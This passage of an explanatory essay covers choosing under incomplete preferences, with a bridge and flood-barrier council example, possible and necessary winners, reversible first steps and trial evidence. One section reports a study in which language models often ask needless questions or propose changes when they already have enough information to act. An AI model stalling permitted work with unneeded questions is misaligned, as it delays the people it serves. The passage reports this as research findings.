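If the council's values are open rather than merely unknown, the question about 5/9 has no correct answer to discover. The council can still answer it, but by answering it decides how much safety will count.

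An answer that settles one choice may not settle the next. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that low regret on one set of options doesn't mean anyone has learned the person's values accurately. Suppose the council decides its safety weight is above 5/9 and adopts P. The model then proposes a repair that scores 9 for safety and 1.5 for speed. This repair beats P only if the weight is above 0.6, so the council needs to ask again.

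### Possible and necessary winners

Sometimes the missing information is how other people would vote. Konczak and Lang (2005) introduced two terms for this case in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*. A *possible winner* wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a *necessary winner* wins under all of them.

Suppose nine councillors each vote for one of three plans, A, B and C. After six votes, A has four, B has two and C has none. B would still win if the last three councillors all chose it, but C would not, so A and B are possible winners and there is no necessary winner yet. If the seventh vote goes to A, B can reach at most four votes against A's five, so A is a necessary winner and nobody needs to wait for the last two councillors.

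Lang (2020) explains in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* that questioning can stop exactly when there is a necessary winner, provided that the voting rule always picks a single winner. A necessary winner also has the smallest possible regret, because no other option can turn out better. But the option whose largest possible regret is smallest may not even be a possible winner. Similarly, Savage's original version of minimax regret picks plan C, although C isn't the best plan in either kind of winter.

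These terms help least when a lot of information is missing, because nearly every option is then a possible winner. Which options are possible winners can also change when new ones are added. In one of Lang's examples, 12 people have given three options five, four and three first places. If one new option arrives, the third option cannot win. At least five of the two leaders' supporters would have to switch to the new option to bring both leaders below the third, and the new option would then win. If two new options arrive, those five votes can split between them, and the third option may win. A council whose model keeps proposing plans may therefore have to reopen questions it had settled.

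The same distinction works when facts about a plan are missing. Huelsman (2024), in *Preference Reasoning Under Partial Alternatives*, gives the example of someone comparing used cameras from online listings that leave out different details. One listing *necessarily dominates* another if it is better however the gaps are filled, and *possibly dominates* it if it is better under at least one way of filling them. Suppose a third bridge repair scores 8 for speed, and engineers know only that its safety score is between 5 and 9. It is better than Q at any score in that range, so the council can drop Q without finding out the exact figure. It beats P at every reasonable weight if its safety score is at least 6, so the council should check whether it reaches 6.

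### Do language models know when to ask?

A model that helps with a choice also has to judge whether a missing preference matters. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* with a simple standard. The model should act when some option is acceptable whatever the missing preference turns out to be. It should ask when every possible preference has an acceptable option but no single option suits them all. When nothing meets the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them.

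In one example, four residents rank four apartments, and the group wants to avoid giving anyone a very low choice. The model doesn't know how one resident ranks apartments 1 and 3, but the same apartment wins either way, so the model should choose it without asking. In the paired task, the unknown comparison is between apartments 1 and 2, and which of them wins depends on the answer, so the model should ask. In another pair, the first task limits the rent to 10,000 and the commute to 18 minutes, and one apartment meets both limits. The second task lowers the rent limit to 7,000. No apartment qualifies, and asking about preferences would not help, so the model should propose raising one of the limits.

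The researchers tested four models on 4,320 such tasks about apartments, meetings, sharing out objects and matching two groups of people. Half of the tasks called for action, and each of these had a partner that called for a question or a change:

| Model | Correct decisions | Both tasks in a pair correct | Wrong when it should have acted | Wrong when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
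| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 11.3% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.2% | 76.4% | 21.7% | 3.8% |

A fourth model, the openly available GPT-OSS-120B, made the right decision on 83.5 percent of the tasks, counting unfinished answers as failures.

The three models in the table mostly erred by asking or proposing changes when they already had enough information. Hosseini and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, that models confidently answered comparisons the information did not settle. The results may differ because Li and colleagues offered asking as a permitted reply. When Hosseini's team added a similar option, Claude also overused it.

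More precise instructions helped. On 2,160 tasks of the same kind, the researchers specified what each kind of reply had to contain, and in a further version they asked for supporting evidence, such as the option the model would choose under each possible preference. Claude's share of correct pairs rose from 74 to 82 percent with the detailed instructions and to 89 percent with the evidence. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 86 to 89 and then 95 percent. When a model asks the council a question, the council can likewise ask which plan the model would recommend after each possible answer. If the plan would be the same every time, the council doesn't need to answer.

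After asking a good question, a model still has to wait for the reply and choose correctly. In a follow-up on 540 tasks that needed a question or a change, GPT-6 Astra made the correct final choice 99 percent of the time. Claude failed more often, frequently because it gave a final answer without waiting for the reply.

The tasks were puzzles with exact solutions, and each had only one source of uncertainty. The standard is also stricter than a busy council needs. It requires another question whenever no option is best in every case, even if the possible loss is as small as the 0.05 points that remained for the bridge. Still, the models' tendency to over-ask may be the less harmful mistake, because a needless question usually takes only a few seconds and acting too early can commit the town to the wrong plan.

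### Starting with a plan that can be reversed

The council may be able to learn more by starting work. Suppose early signs will show by December what kind of winter it is, and the council can then switch plans. If it started with A and the winter is severe, a late switch to B still yields 60 instead of 100. If it started with B and the winter is mild, a switch to A yields only 20, because the town can't resell the barriers. The calculation works backwards from December, when the council will make whichever switch the signs call for:

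start with A: 100(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 100 − 40*p*

start with B: 20(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 20 + 80*p*

| First step | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with A | 92 | 80 | 76 |
| Start with B | 36 | 60 | 68 |

The council could not rank A and B as final choices, but starting with A is better than starting with B at every value of *p* in the range. The council still doesn't know which winter is coming, but it can choose because a mistake with A is easier to correct.

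If both plans were equally easy to reverse, with a late switch yielding 60 in either direction, they would stay unranked. The order would still flip at 0.5, but the council would have less to lose because A's largest regret would fall from 20 to 8. The council should also decide in advance what would justify a switch, because a series of switches that each seem acceptable can leave it worse off than when it started.

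### The limits of waiting and trials

Starting with A keeps its advantage only if the signs arrive early enough. If they came in January, a switch to B might yield only 40. At a probability of 0.6, starting with B would then be better, by 68 to 64, so neither first step would be better over the whole range of probabilities. Under these assumptions, a late switch has to yield at least 47 for A to stay ahead over that range.

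Doing nothing while waiting is also a plan, and the council should include it in the table with its own payoffs. While the council waits, a contractor's offer may expire or a damaged bridge can get worse. For a crew with ten seconds to choose a weapon, the time lost by asking another question may outweigh any benefit from the answer.

Some plans can't be tried in part. A flood barrier that covers half of the riverfront may protect nobody, because the water comes in through the other half. Testing the finished barrier in a mild winter would show almost nothing about how it would perform in a severe one. Trials work better for plans made of many similar pieces, such as a new road surface that the council can lay on one street first.

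Even a successful trial may miss harms that appear late. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the new surface has a fault that makes it crack after a few winters, and that a six-week trial would reveal the fault, if it exists, only one time in ten. After a trial with no problems, the probability of a fault is:

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 0.28

The trial has lowered the risk from 30 to 28 percent. A trial that caught the fault nine times in ten would have lowered it to about 4 percent. Laying the surface on more streets for the same six weeks wouldn't help if the cracks take longer than that to form. The council would learn more from a town that laid the same surface ten years ago.
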